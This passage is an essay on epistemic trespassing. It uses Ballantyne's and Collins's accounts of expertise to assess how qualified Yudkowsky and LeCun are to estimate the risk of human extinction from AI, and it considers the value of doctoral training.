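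The farmers are still a better example for self-taught people in general than for Yudkowsky. They had spent their lives with sheep and could see when they made a mistake. Yudkowsky has spent more than 20 years thinking about superintelligence but has never been able to observe one.

Collins and colleagues add that expertise carries over to a second field only if the person has at least interactional expertise there. LeCun would have to know the arguments about AI risk well enough to discuss them with the people who make them, and Yudkowsky would have to know deep learning equally well. They also separate technical questions from political ones, and say that anyone with a stake may take part in the political ones. Extinction would affect everyone, so Yudkowsky needs no expertise to argue that a 5% chance of it is unacceptable, but he does need expertise to claim that the chance is above 99%.

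### Ballantyne on trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne takes expertise to mean having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A degree in the subject is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise in this sense.

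Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is the cause of the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The risk of human extinction from AI is also a hybridized question, since it involves machine learning, computer security, economics and international politics, so almost anyone who answers it confidently is trespassing in at least one field outside their expertise.

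A trespasser might defend himself by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. LeCun comes close to this defence when he compares "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion. Ballantyne accepts it from people who dismiss astrology, but warns that outsiders find it much easier to call a field worthless than to know that it is. LeCun would need more than the comparison to support this defence, since researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley have built on the shutdown problem.

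Yudkowsky is more likely to argue that his skills transfer, because much of his writing teaches general methods of reasoning. The experimental evidence for such transfer is mixed. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But the new task was very similar to the old one. Brazilian children who could work out prices while selling food in the street failed at similar sums with pencil and paper in a classroom. Ballantyne concludes that people should not assume their skills have transferred until they have a record in the new field, and Yudkowsky's record in deep learning is thin.

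Ballantyne limits his paper to scholars and researchers, so he may not count Yudkowsky as a trespasser. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, use a wider definition that covers anyone without expertise who forms an opinion from their own reading of the evidence. They think trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided the trespasser has a good sense of how and to whom to defer. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith points out that someone has to decide where a field's boundaries lie. It is not obvious that the subject of human extinction belongs to computer scientists.

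Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field, work with people who know it, or lower their confidence. Olah did roughly the last of these at the Vatican, when he admitted that he did not know what his team's stranger findings meant. Yudkowsky, who puts the danger above 99%, and LeCun, who treats it as negligible, would have to lower their confidence the most. If both did, they would move towards the estimates between them, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. Persuading Yudkowsky to be less certain would therefore not show that AI is safe.

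### Breadth and compulsory criticism

Doctoral training may help people make better forecasts of catastrophe, even though a doctorate does not test such forecasts. American doctoral students have to pass courses and examinations in parts of the subject they would never have chosen. Self-taught people can follow their own interests and may not find out what they have missed. Ballantyne cites research suggesting that people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge they would need to notice how little they know. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had made poor use of existing work on decision theory, a problem that a supervisor would probably have caught.

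Hanson, Christiano, Garfinkel and Schwarz have all criticized Yudkowsky's work in detail, and few doctoral students get that much attention. But none of these critics could make him revise anything, whereas examiners can withhold a degree from a student who ignores their criticism.

Olah had no degree either, but he spent his early career with people who could correct him, first Nielsen and then the researchers at Google. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he founded his institute. This difference probably matters more than any difference in their schooling, and it is easy to miss in the defenders' comparison.

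It is uncertain how much this training improves a forecast of extinction. Yudkowsky's argument depends on claims about how training shapes a system's behaviour, and a broad knowledge of machine learning should help someone avoid mistakes about this. It helps less in predicting what a machine far more capable than any person would do. Students also no longer have to face the criticism after they graduate. LeCun, who finished his doctorate in 1987, has never had to revise his views on extinction to satisfy an examiner.
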